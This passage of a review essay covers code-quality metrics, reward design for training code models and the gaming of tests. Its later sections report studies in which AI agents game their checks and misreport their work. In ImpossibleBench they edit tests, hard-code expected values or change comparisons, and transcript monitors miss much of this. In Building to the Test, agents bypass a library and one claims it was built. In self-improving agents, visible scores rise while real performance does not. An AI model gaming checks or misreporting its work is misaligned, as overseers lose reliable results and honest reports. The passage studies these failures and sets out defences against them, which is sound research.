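Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, found the reverse on the Maintainability Index when models worked on existing software. Their benchmark contains 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, agents start from an old version of a project and try to pass the tests of a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. On the tasks that agents solved, code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than human code on Pylint, which mainly reflects style conventions, but code from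 all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index.

Chen and colleagues conclude that model-written code looks clean on the surface but is inherently complex, whereas human code has simpler logic. The index can't really support this because it depends mostly on size. They also report that the models changed fewer lines than the human developers. This may be because people moved code into new functions and files, while the models added to existing ones. Moving code this way can raise the index whether or not the split makes sense.

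Code with different problems can also get similar overall scores. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared model-written and human code for 2,735 tasks. Overall readability was broadly similar, but the types of readability problems differed. A team that used only the overall score wouldn't know which problems to look for.

### Whether metrics predict later trouble

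Maintainable code is code that people or agents can change without undue trouble, so researchers can also test it by making changes. In *SWE-CI*, the agents work in up to 20 rounds, and each round builds on the code from the one before. After each round, the benchmark counts how many tests pass and converts the number to a score a between −1 and 1. If the old version passes 40 tests and the target version passes 60, code that passes 50 scores 0.5. Code that passes only 30 scores −0.25, because it broke a quarter of the tests that used to pass. The final score is a weighted average over N rounds:

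EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, so poor early decisions should be penalised more heavily. Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in fewer than half. These two also scored worse than human code on the Maintainability Index, so doing worse than human code on that index is a poor guide to which models keep existing features working.

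However, an agent's EvoScore also depends on its general programming ability. A strong agent may cope with its own messy code, while a weak one may fail on clean code. Separating programming ability from code quality requires giving the same agent code from different writers.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared the two using problems from real software projects. They removed the bodies of the functions involved in each problem and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's code only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour and did not already solve the original problem. The same model then tried to solve that problem twice, once starting from the agent's code and once from the original human code. The experiment used 1,377 problems from four benchmarks and four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

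In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, fewer attempts succeeded when the model built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better with agent code on two benchmarks. Claude did better on a third, but that comparison used only 16 problems.

Models may also find human code easier to build on because they saw the original projects, or the real fixes, during training. The results don't clearly support this explanation. The average drop was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified (3.8 points), which OpenAI stopped using partly because of such contamination, than on SWE-Bench Pro (6.7 points), which it recommended instead.

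Patel and colleagues then ran a regression on 405 of the cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, to find out what predicted the result. The regression included the differences between agent and human code in cyclomatic complexity, Cognitive Complexity, Halstead volume and number of statements. An odds ratio of 1 means a measure had no association with the result.

| Feature of the inherited agent code | Odds ratio for success only on human code | 95% interval |
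|---|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Higher Cognitive Complexity | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Higher Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| More statements | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |

None of the four static metrics predicted which attempt would fail. The intervals are wide, so moderate effects remain possible. The metrics also overlap so much that a regression may not be able to separate their effects. In the second step, changes with more statements were associated with failure on agent code, but the number of statements can't serve as an early warning because it isn't available until the model has made the later change.

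Changes to input checks and error handling were the clearest warning sign in the inherited code. Suppose the human version of the parcel function raises an error for an impossible weight, while the agent's version returns 0:

```python
if not 0 < weight <= 30:
    return 0
```

The two versions have the same number of decisions and lines, so their cyclomatic complexity is the same, but a later feature that relies on the error will work with only one of them. The damage is similar to that from removing the defences in the previous section, which the analyzers also didn't report.

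This result relies on an LLM judge to identify the changes, although Patel and colleagues checked 50 of its labels by hand and got a similar odds ratio of 1.70 with a second judge. The judge linked the failing test directly to such a change in only 20.6% of the cases it examined, and the regression explains little of the variation. The experiment measures how maintainable the code is for agents, but human developers might struggle with different things.

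*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests how problems build up as agents repeatedly extend their own code. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best one solved 14.8% of the checkpoints. The benchmark measures structural erosion (how much complexity is concentrated in a few places) and verbosity (the share of redundant code). Both rose in most runs, and faster than in the histories of a sample of human-maintained Python projects. Asking agents for better quality improved the initial code but did not stop the erosion. Both measures are static, so their rise doesn't by itself show that the code became harder to change.

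### Why a useful ranking can fail as a target

Despite these problems, quality scores can help sort code that nobody has tried to optimise for them. GPT-6.1 Sol reached a correlation of 0.65 for whole classes, which means it would pick the less readable of two classes about 72% of the time. A team with hundreds of classes and time to review twenty would do far better choosing those twenty by such a score than at random.

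The same correlation is less helpful for choosing between several versions of one program. If the score and readability are jointly normal with correlation r, picking a program k standard deviations above average on the score gives an expected readability gain of r × k standard deviations. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates is expected to be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, so a correlation of 0.54 gives a gain of about 1, and a correlation of 0.25 gives about 0.45. These figures are probably too high, because the studies compared code that did different things and varied widely in length, while 16 answers to the same task are more alike. A score that works mainly because short code is easier to read predicts readability less well when the candidates are similar in length.

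In a feedback loop, the model can also edit the code, and correlations with human ratings of existing code say little about how a score responds to edits. *Back to the Future* tested this with 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects. A program applied 13 kinds of changes that should make code harder to read, such as replacing names with unrelated ones, inserting branches that never run, or replacing a number with the sum of two variables. In the parcel function, the last kind would turn `return 12` into:

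```python
a = 5
b = 7
return a + b
```

Posnett's model and GPT-6.1 Sol correlated about equally well with the six sets of human ratings, averaging 0.53 and 0.54. But GPT-6.1 Sol gave lower scores to 95.5% of the altered Java classes, while Posnett's model gave lower scores to only 33.5% and the same or higher scores to the rest. An agent optimising Posnett's score could make many of these changes without lowering it, and might raise it.

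An individual human reader's ratings also correlate with the average rating at only about 0.5, but readers make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when several people rate the same code. A formula makes the same mistake every time, so once a model finds an edit that raises the score without improving the code, that edit will keep working on other programs.

GPT-6.1 Sol's result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Nobody asked human readers to rate the altered classes, and *Back to the Future* acknowledges that garbled names and injected code make the worse version obvious. The changes also weren't designed to win a judge's approval, whereas an optimiser would search for ones that do, such as the comment that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to accept incorrect programs.

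## Training on correctness and several quality measures together

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained models on unit tests and a broad quality score together, then showed the models' code to human annotators. Their approach was similar to the combined reward that Yao and colleagues used in REAL.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a model's answers with each other. The model writes several answers to the same task, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then computes how far each answer is above or below the group:

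advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, the algorithm behind REAL, needs a second model to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers. GRPO then divides each answer's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in reward can count as much as large ones. If the two answers in a group earn 0.70 and 0.64, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71, the same as if they had earned 1 and 0.

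### A reward built from many analyzers

Robeyns and Aitchison started from the standards of the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, which describe faults in words but come without a program to detect them. Their library combines existing tools such as Pylint, Bandit and MyPy with new detectors, and covers four groups of faults:

- **Maintainability:** high cyclomatic complexity, unused code, too many arguments or branches, missing docstrings, poor names
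- **Security:** injection risks, weak cryptography, secrets written into the code, packages with known vulnerabilities
- **Performance:** joining text piece by piece in a loop, reading files inside a loop, deeply nested data
- **Reliability:** errors that the code catches and ignores, endless loops, missing or wrong types

A finding weighs 0.5 if it is only informative, 1 if its severity is low, 2.5 if medium, 5 if high and 10 if critical. With W for the total weight,

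quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

The format term checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and correctness is the share of unit tests that the code passes.

The quality score falls steeply at first. A single low-severity finding halves it and lowers the reward by 0.25, almost as much as failing every test does. In a program with two critical findings, fixing one raises the reward by only 0.02.

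Correctness is one term in the sum and not a gate, so a stub can do well:

| Program | Correctness | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no findings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works, one low finding | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Clean stub that fails every test | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Works, one medium finding | 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

If the last two programs were the only answers in a group, GRPO would push the model towards the stub. Under REAL's reward, they would at least tie.

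### The comparison with a control run

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small open models on 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had found standard benchmark problems too simple to show differences in quality, so each new problem came with flawed starter code to improve. The control runs used the same training without the quality term. The table shows results on validation problems that the models had not trained on.

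| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The two larger models gained quality without losing correctness. OLMo passed over a quarter fewer tests than it otherwise would have, although the paper concludes that quality rose "without any degradation in the functional correctness". OLMo's reward under the formula still increased, because the failed tests lowered it by 0.026 and the cleaner code raised it by 0.037.

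The paper also reports a total reward, which rises most for OLMo, from 0.410 to 0.631. But the quality and correctness terms alone would give OLMo's control run 0.487, so the control totals seem to leave out quality. If quality is counted in both runs, the two terms together rise by 0.01 for OLMo, 0.02 for Llama and 0.09 for Qwen.

Qwen's higher pass rate is surprising, because the control run had no quality term competing with the goal of passing tests. Robeyns and Aitchison report only one figure per model and don't report how much results vary between runs, so the quality term may not have caused the difference.

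### What the annotators preferred

To check for gaming, Robeyns and Aitchison showed annotators pairs of unlabelled solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order, and had them pick the one they thought was of higher quality. The annotators picked the solution from the model trained for quality in 125 of 159 comparisons (78.6%, 95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

This is better evidence than the QRS or REAL experiments provide, because the annotators played no part in the training and the control run differed only in the quality term. The annotators' preference also makes it unlikely that the model learned to write stubs.

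Still, the result covers only Qwen, which improved more than the other models on both quality and tests. Its test pass rate was 12 points higher than the control's, so annotators may sometimes have picked a program because the other one was visibly broken. A comparison for OLMo, whose code got cleaner but less correct, would have been more informative. The paper describes the annotators as experts but doesn't say how many there were. If two or three people made all the choices, the interval understates the uncertainty about what other programmers would prefer.

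The annotators also judged code by looking at it, and some of the features the library rewards, such as type declarations, are easy to see. One published sample from the quality-trained model is a function that multiplies a list of numbers. It has type declarations, comments and a named limit, but its declared return type is an integer, and it returns the text "Overflow" when the product is too large. The sample also has an unused import. The library is supposed to detect both faults.

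Another sample computes an MD5 hash of its input for no reason. The control's version of that program is worse, because it sorts the list before counting the pairs of numbers that are out of order, so the count is always zero.

The quality-trained models wrote shorter code on average, which may explain part of the annotators' preference for it. Readers tend to like shorter code, and the library adds up findings without dividing by length, so it favours short programs too. Removing unused imports and pointless variables also shortens code, so the shorter code may reflect real improvement. Robeyns and Aitchison could have checked how often the annotators chose the shorter snippet.

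It is also unclear whether training was necessary. When Kadam compared training-time techniques with best-of-n at equal compute, they clearly beat it only on issue counts from their own analyzers. Robeyns and Aitchison didn't compare their models with best-of-n, so the annotators' preference shows only that training with the quality term beat training without it.

### D-LiFT: accuracy before readability

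In *D-LiFT*, Zou, Cai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models that clean up decompiled code, with a reward in which readability can never make up for an error. In one example of the problem this addresses, they asked an OpenAI model to make a decompiled function more readable, and it replaced the error number `0x16` with the name `EBUSY`. The name is easier to read but wrong, because `0x16` is hexadecimal for 22 and `EBUSY` is error 16.

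Their reward, the D-Score, applies its checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. If the code doesn't compile, even after automatic repairs such as adding missing libraries, it scores −3.
2. If symbolic execution finds that its return values differ from the original program's, it scores −2.
3. If it makes a different number of calls to external functions, it scores −1.5.
4. If it passes all three checks, it receives a readability score between −1 and 1.

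The readability score compares the code with the decompiler's own output. A quarter of the score comes from a readability model by Buse and Weimer, who had 120 people rate 100 snippets, and the rest comes from features of the Relative Readability Index, such as the number of `goto` labels. Code gets credit for readability only after it passes the checks, so correct code that is hard to read always outscores readable code that fails one. Failing answers receive different penalties, which gives GRPO something to learn from even when every answer in a group is wrong. Asjad later adopted the same rule, using an accuracy check.

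These checks are much stricter than the graph comparison in the QRS. They would detect the error if the parcel function returned 13 instead of 12. When Zou and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand, 94.5% of the D-Score's accuracy verdicts were right. But the checks failed to finish on about a fifth of the 1,948 functions, and the experiments left those functions out. As the paper describes them, the checks also don't cover what a function writes to memory. One function in the paper copies 16 bytes from one place to another, returns nothing and makes no external calls, so an empty version might pass.

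The training set consisted of 300 functions that Ghidra had decompiled accurately. Before training, the three models broke 34% to 54% of such functions when trying to improve them. The next table compares each model with its untrained version on 725 other accurate functions. It counts a function under accuracy if the change fixed or introduced an error, and under readability otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy better | Accuracy worse | Readability better | Readability worse |
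|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 153 | 27 | 202 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 105 | 14 | 256 | 116 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 154 | 28 | 114 | 150 |

Training clearly reduced the models' errors. Its effect on readability was less consistent, and Llama's code became less readable more often than more readable. The Llama figures are uncertain because the paper's text gives 312 improvements and 165 regressions in total, while its table gives 268 and 178.

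D-LiFT improved 68.2% of the functions. This figure includes a selection step, in which the system keeps whichever version has the highest D-Score: Ghidra's, the untrained model's or the trained model's. The selected code therefore can't score lower than Ghidra's. The system chose the untrained model's version for 20.9% of the functions.

D-LiFT did much worse on 548 functions that Ghidra had decompiled incorrectly. Even the best output from all six models, trained and untrained, improved only 44 of them. In the 25 improved functions that Zou and colleagues reviewed, a model had replaced a variable of unknown type with an array. This reduced compiler errors but sometimes changed the code's meaning. A change from −3 to −2 counts as an improvement on this scale, even though the function is still wrong.

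Nobody rated the readability of the results. Zou and colleagues treat their readability score as valid because user studies support both of the measures it is based on. But those studies used code that nobody had optimised for the score, and D-LiFT also adapts the measures. The manual review of 100 changes looked for the causes of errors and did not assess readability. The evidence for better accuracy is therefore fairly good, but the only evidence for better readability is the score used to train the models.

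*RlDecompiler*, another decompiler project, rewards valid syntax, similarity of syntax trees, successful compilation and passing tests. It has no separate readability term.

### Learning the reward from examples

Both projects compute rewards from hand-chosen rules and formulas. A reward model instead learns to score code from examples. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. In each pair, one program is better by at least one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. Many pairs are the old and new versions of a file that a developer changed on GitHub. The models learn to give the better program a higher score on the criterion specified in an instruction.

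On test pairs for readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model chose the better version 87.6% of the time. The best existing model in the comparison did so 75.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. But 1,371 of the 1,499 pairs came from the same kind of GitHub search as the training data, though from different projects. Language models decided which changes counted as improvements in style, so the 87.6% partly measures agreement with those models.

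Paul and colleagues also tested the models on programs altered to fool a judge. The largest model still chose the correct program in 81% to 83% of the pairs, while the smallest did little better than guessing. This test measured correctness, so it doesn't show whether useless comments or longer names would raise a readability score.

The Themis paper presents Themis as a source of rewards for training, but its experiments use it to score and rank existing programs. None of the experiments trains a code-writing model on Themis's readability score and then checks the results with people or another independent measure.

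### When different successes look alike

Most projects that train on several rewards add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information, a problem that doesn't arise with a single reward. Suppose a program can earn 1 point for passing its tests and 1 point for having no analyzer findings, and GRPO compares two programs at a time. If one program earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one point or two, because GRPO divides by the spread of the two totals.

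Their method, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. A last step rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, the two methods give these advantages:

| Program A | Program B | Rewards added first | Advantages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing | Clean, fails tests | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
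| Earns nothing | Clean, passes tests | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Passes tests, not clean | Clean, fails tests | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO separates the first two cases but not the third. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO also preserves differences between answers with equal total rewards, and give an example with three answers. But each answer in that example earns exactly one of the two rewards, so its two advantages cancel unless the rewards have different weights.

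In larger groups, GDPO can distinguish such answers by giving more credit for the rarer success. Suppose that one of four programs passes the tests but isn't clean, two are clean but fail the tests, and the fourth fails the tests and isn't clean. Adding the rewards before normalizing them gives the first three programs the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the program that passes the tests and 0.37 to each of the clean ones.

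*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, describes a related problem in which a reward that varies much more than the others dominates the total, whatever the weights were meant to achieve. Suppose some programs in a group pass every test and the others pass none, while their naming scores are all 0.50 or 0.54. Naming then hardly affects the total. If each reward is normalised separately, a difference of 0.04 in naming can count as much as passing all the tests. This helps if the naming score is accurate, but magnifies the score's mistakes if it is a poor proxy.

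### Paying the easier reward only after the harder one

A model can still optimise mainly for the easier reward after normalisation. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. One model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps, and its correctness fell at first. With a larger model, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

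They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, so training had traded some brevity for correctness, as intended. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were over the limit.

For programming problems, Liu and colleagues used three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward given only if the code passed every test, and a reward for running without errors. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both methods.

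| Benchmark | Tests passed, GRPO | Tests passed, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO | Errors, GRPO | Errors, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.1% | 67.8% | 11.2% | 8.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 15.8% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 69.5% | 69.4% | 16.9% | 13.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 44.4% | 45.1% | 14.7% | 10.6% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

With three rewards, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO and had fewer overlong answers and errors. Without the third, its pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on every benchmark. All the coding runs gave the length reward only when the code was correct, so they don't show how much that condition helped. None of the rewards measured readability, and the length limit applied to the model's whole response, including its reasoning.

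The reward for running without errors had no such condition, so even an empty program could earn it. Adding this reward to GDPO reduced errors on Taco from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. Some programs that used to crash may have given wrong answers instead. Liu and colleagues don't examine the programs, so it isn't clear whether the model fixed its mistakes or learned to hide them, for example by catching every error and returning a default value.

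## When the correctness check is itself gamed

Most of the defences described so far depend on a correctness check. REAL averages unit test results with those of its detectors, the loop by Blyth and colleagues never replaces a passing program with a failing one, and D-LiFT gives no credit for readability until the code passes its accuracy checks. But a test suite is also a proxy measure. It runs a program on only a few inputs, so wrong code can pass, and a system that optimises for passing can find such code.

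### Tests that accept wrong code or reject correct code

HumanEval, a popular early benchmark for code-writing models, consists of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) investigated how much wrong code these tests let through. Its tool, EvalPlus, gives ChatGPT the reference solution to a task and asks for inputs that test difficult cases. It then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the reference solution and the model's code on every input and counts any difference in output as an error. This raised the average to 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many.

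One task is to find the common elements of two lists and return them in sorted order. ChatGPT sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests didn't catch the mistake.

Across 26 models, the larger suite lowered pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k programs passes. The largest drop ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the larger suite. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong. The models are long out of date, but the result still gives an idea of how much a small handwritten test suite can miss.

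Tests can also reject correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. At least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are therefore faulty. Contamination was one reason OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

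OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, many are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real projects.

For example, a task might ask for a function that prices parcels without giving its name, while the tests call `postage_price`. A correct function with any other name fails, so a model that passes has guessed the name, remembered it from training or found it somewhere. The Decoder also reports that some models did look up answers, copying fixes from the projects' commit histories.

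### Why more sampling doesn't remove wrong programs

If a model often fails, the simplest remedy is to keep drawing programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this has a fixed limit when the tests accept some wrong programs. Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass, and 75% fail. The share of passing programs that are correct is

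20 / (20 + 5) = 80%

and drawing more programs doesn't change it:

| Maximum number of programs drawn | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program | Ends with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 13.7% | 31.6% |
| 16 | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

In every row, one in five accepted programs is wrong. The extra draws turn failures visible to the user into a mix of correct programs and hidden mistakes.

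Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes this worse. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and 80% of programs for them are correct while the rest fail the tests. On the hard half, 2% of programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. About 6% of accepted programs are wrong with one attempt per task. This rises to 17% with five attempts and 36% with unlimited attempts, because the system solves the easy tasks early and spends its later attempts on the hard ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy here is to stop after three attempts, even if sampling is free.

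Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, using the original tests to accept programs and the EvalPlus tests to grade them. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At lower penalties, the best number varied a lot between models. Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often. For some of these models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of sampling would have raised their accuracy to that level.

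The wrong programs that passed also followed instructions about naming, comments and length less closely than the correct ones did. A readability score might therefore help filter them out, at least in code that nobody has optimised for the score.

But a quality score can also favour the wrong programs. With the shares in the table, 16 draws have a 56% chance of including at least one wrong program that passes the correctness check. If the system picks the passing program with the best Maintainability Index, for example, it will tend to choose a parcel function without its weight check over the correct version.

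A test that rejects correct code is even worse. If it rejects all of the correct 20%, only the wrong 5% can pass, so the system ends with a wrong program in 56% of cases after 16 draws and in over 99% after 100.

These calculations assume independent draws. In a feedback loop, the shares change from one attempt to the next, because the model sees which tests failed and can use that to correct its mistakes or to fit the code to the tests.

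### Tests that contradict the task

A programmer who finds that a test is wrong should report it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what language models do in this situation. They took 103 hard algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the task description. The one-off version changes one expected value, so for the parcel function, `assert price(6) == 12` might become `assert price(6) == 13`. The conflicting version includes both lines, which no ordinary function can satisfy. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered tests that the original fix or an unchanged program could pass.

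The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. They were instructed to follow the description over the tests, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated, so there were only 13 of its cheating runs to classify across two set-ups. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

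Some agents gamed the tests in one or more of four ways. They edited the tests, recognised a test's input and returned the expected value, recorded earlier calls so that the same call could return different results, or changed how values were compared. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

Several changes reduced cheating, but few worked for every model:

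| Change | Conflicting tasks from | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | not reported |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | not reported | 55% → 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

The 76% figure was measured with a strict prompt already in place. Making the tests read-only helped most with models that usually edit them, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it doesn't prevent other ways of cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

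Zhong and colleagues also had language models check transcripts for cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, the agent justified following the faulty test as backward compatibility.

These rates come from 2025 models given deliberately impossible tasks, and they don't measure how often models cheat on tasks they can solve honestly. But the SWE-bench audits suggest that faulty tests are common, and a loop that requires code to pass tests creates the same incentive to cheat whenever one of those tests is wrong. Giving the model a way to report a bad test takes little effort, and it removed most of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 on conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

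### A working demo and an unused library

Code can pass accurate tests and still not be what the user asked for. Suppose a shop orders a reusable module that prices parcels, and tests it by clicking through a demonstration web page. A developer could write the prices directly into the page and leave the module empty. Every test would pass, but the shop would have no working module to reuse.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, saw coding agents do much the same. They used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each agent received a working data table written for the web framework React and had to rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, and the original table passes all of them. The tests run on a demo application because a library does nothing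 until an application uses it.

In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve they could run the tests as often as they liked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. In six of those twelve, the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Afterwards, the researchers checked whether the demo used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, or implemented these features itself.

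| Access to tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| With the warning | Claude | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With the warning | GPT | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the warning | Claude | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the warning | GPT | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent never used the tests. The other eleven runs with access scored 221 or 222, and in seven of them the demo did at least part of the library's work. One GPT agent put everything into a single 1,758-line application file and delivered no library, although its final message presented the library as implemented.

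To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced parts of the library with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In a GPT run, disabling the library's resizing code left all 29 resizing tests passing. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. This is an easy way to find out whether a test suite depends on the code it is supposed to check.

Claude's work was worse in other ways even when its demo used the library. All three of its runs without tests included a package manifest, which others need to install the library, and at least ten test files that Claude wrote itself. None of its six runs with tests included either.

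Ma and colleagues don't consider this reward hacking, because a correct library passes the tests and the agents can't read the test code. But an application without a library also passes, so the tests don't fully check this task. This is gaming in the ordinary sense, because the score rose while what it was meant to measure got worse or disappeared.

The comparison with the runs without tests is weaker than it looks in the table. The agents in those runs wrote no demo, so the researchers built one for each library, and their demos naturally used the library. The zeros confirm that the libraries contained working code, but these agents had no demo in which to duplicate that code. The study also covers only one task, with three runs per combination.

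### Self-improving agents and held-out tasks

An agent that optimises code for many steps has more time to find such gaps. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues that they later reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), measured this with two kinds of task. In 43 tasks, agents sped up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, while the researchers measured how fast a whole AI model trained when it used the kernel. In the other ten tasks, agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. They saw scores on a limited set of cases, while the researchers scored the algorithms on the full set.

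Three models worked on each task for 100 steps. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the held-out score didn't. Across all experiments, this happened in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations. Without countermeasures, the rate for kernel optimisations ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

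On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that really improved grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these figures hacking rates, but the body describes them as this gap, which fits better because the hacking rates were over 70%.

These rates probably include many cases where the visible score was misleading even though the agent hadn't exploited anything. For example, if a kernel takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 0.5% faster, and measurement noise could easily hide the gain.

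Zhao and colleagues also tested a countermeasure called retrospection, in which the model reviews the history of its search for signs of reward hacking and uses what it finds in later steps. They triggered it at random after a step or whenever the visible score reached a new best.

| When the model reviewed its search | Hacking rate, GPU kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
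| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A 15% probability of review helped while 10% and 20% didn't, for no obvious reason, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate for kernels and the highest for algorithms. Retrospection leaves the visible score unchanged, so the search still selects whatever scores best.

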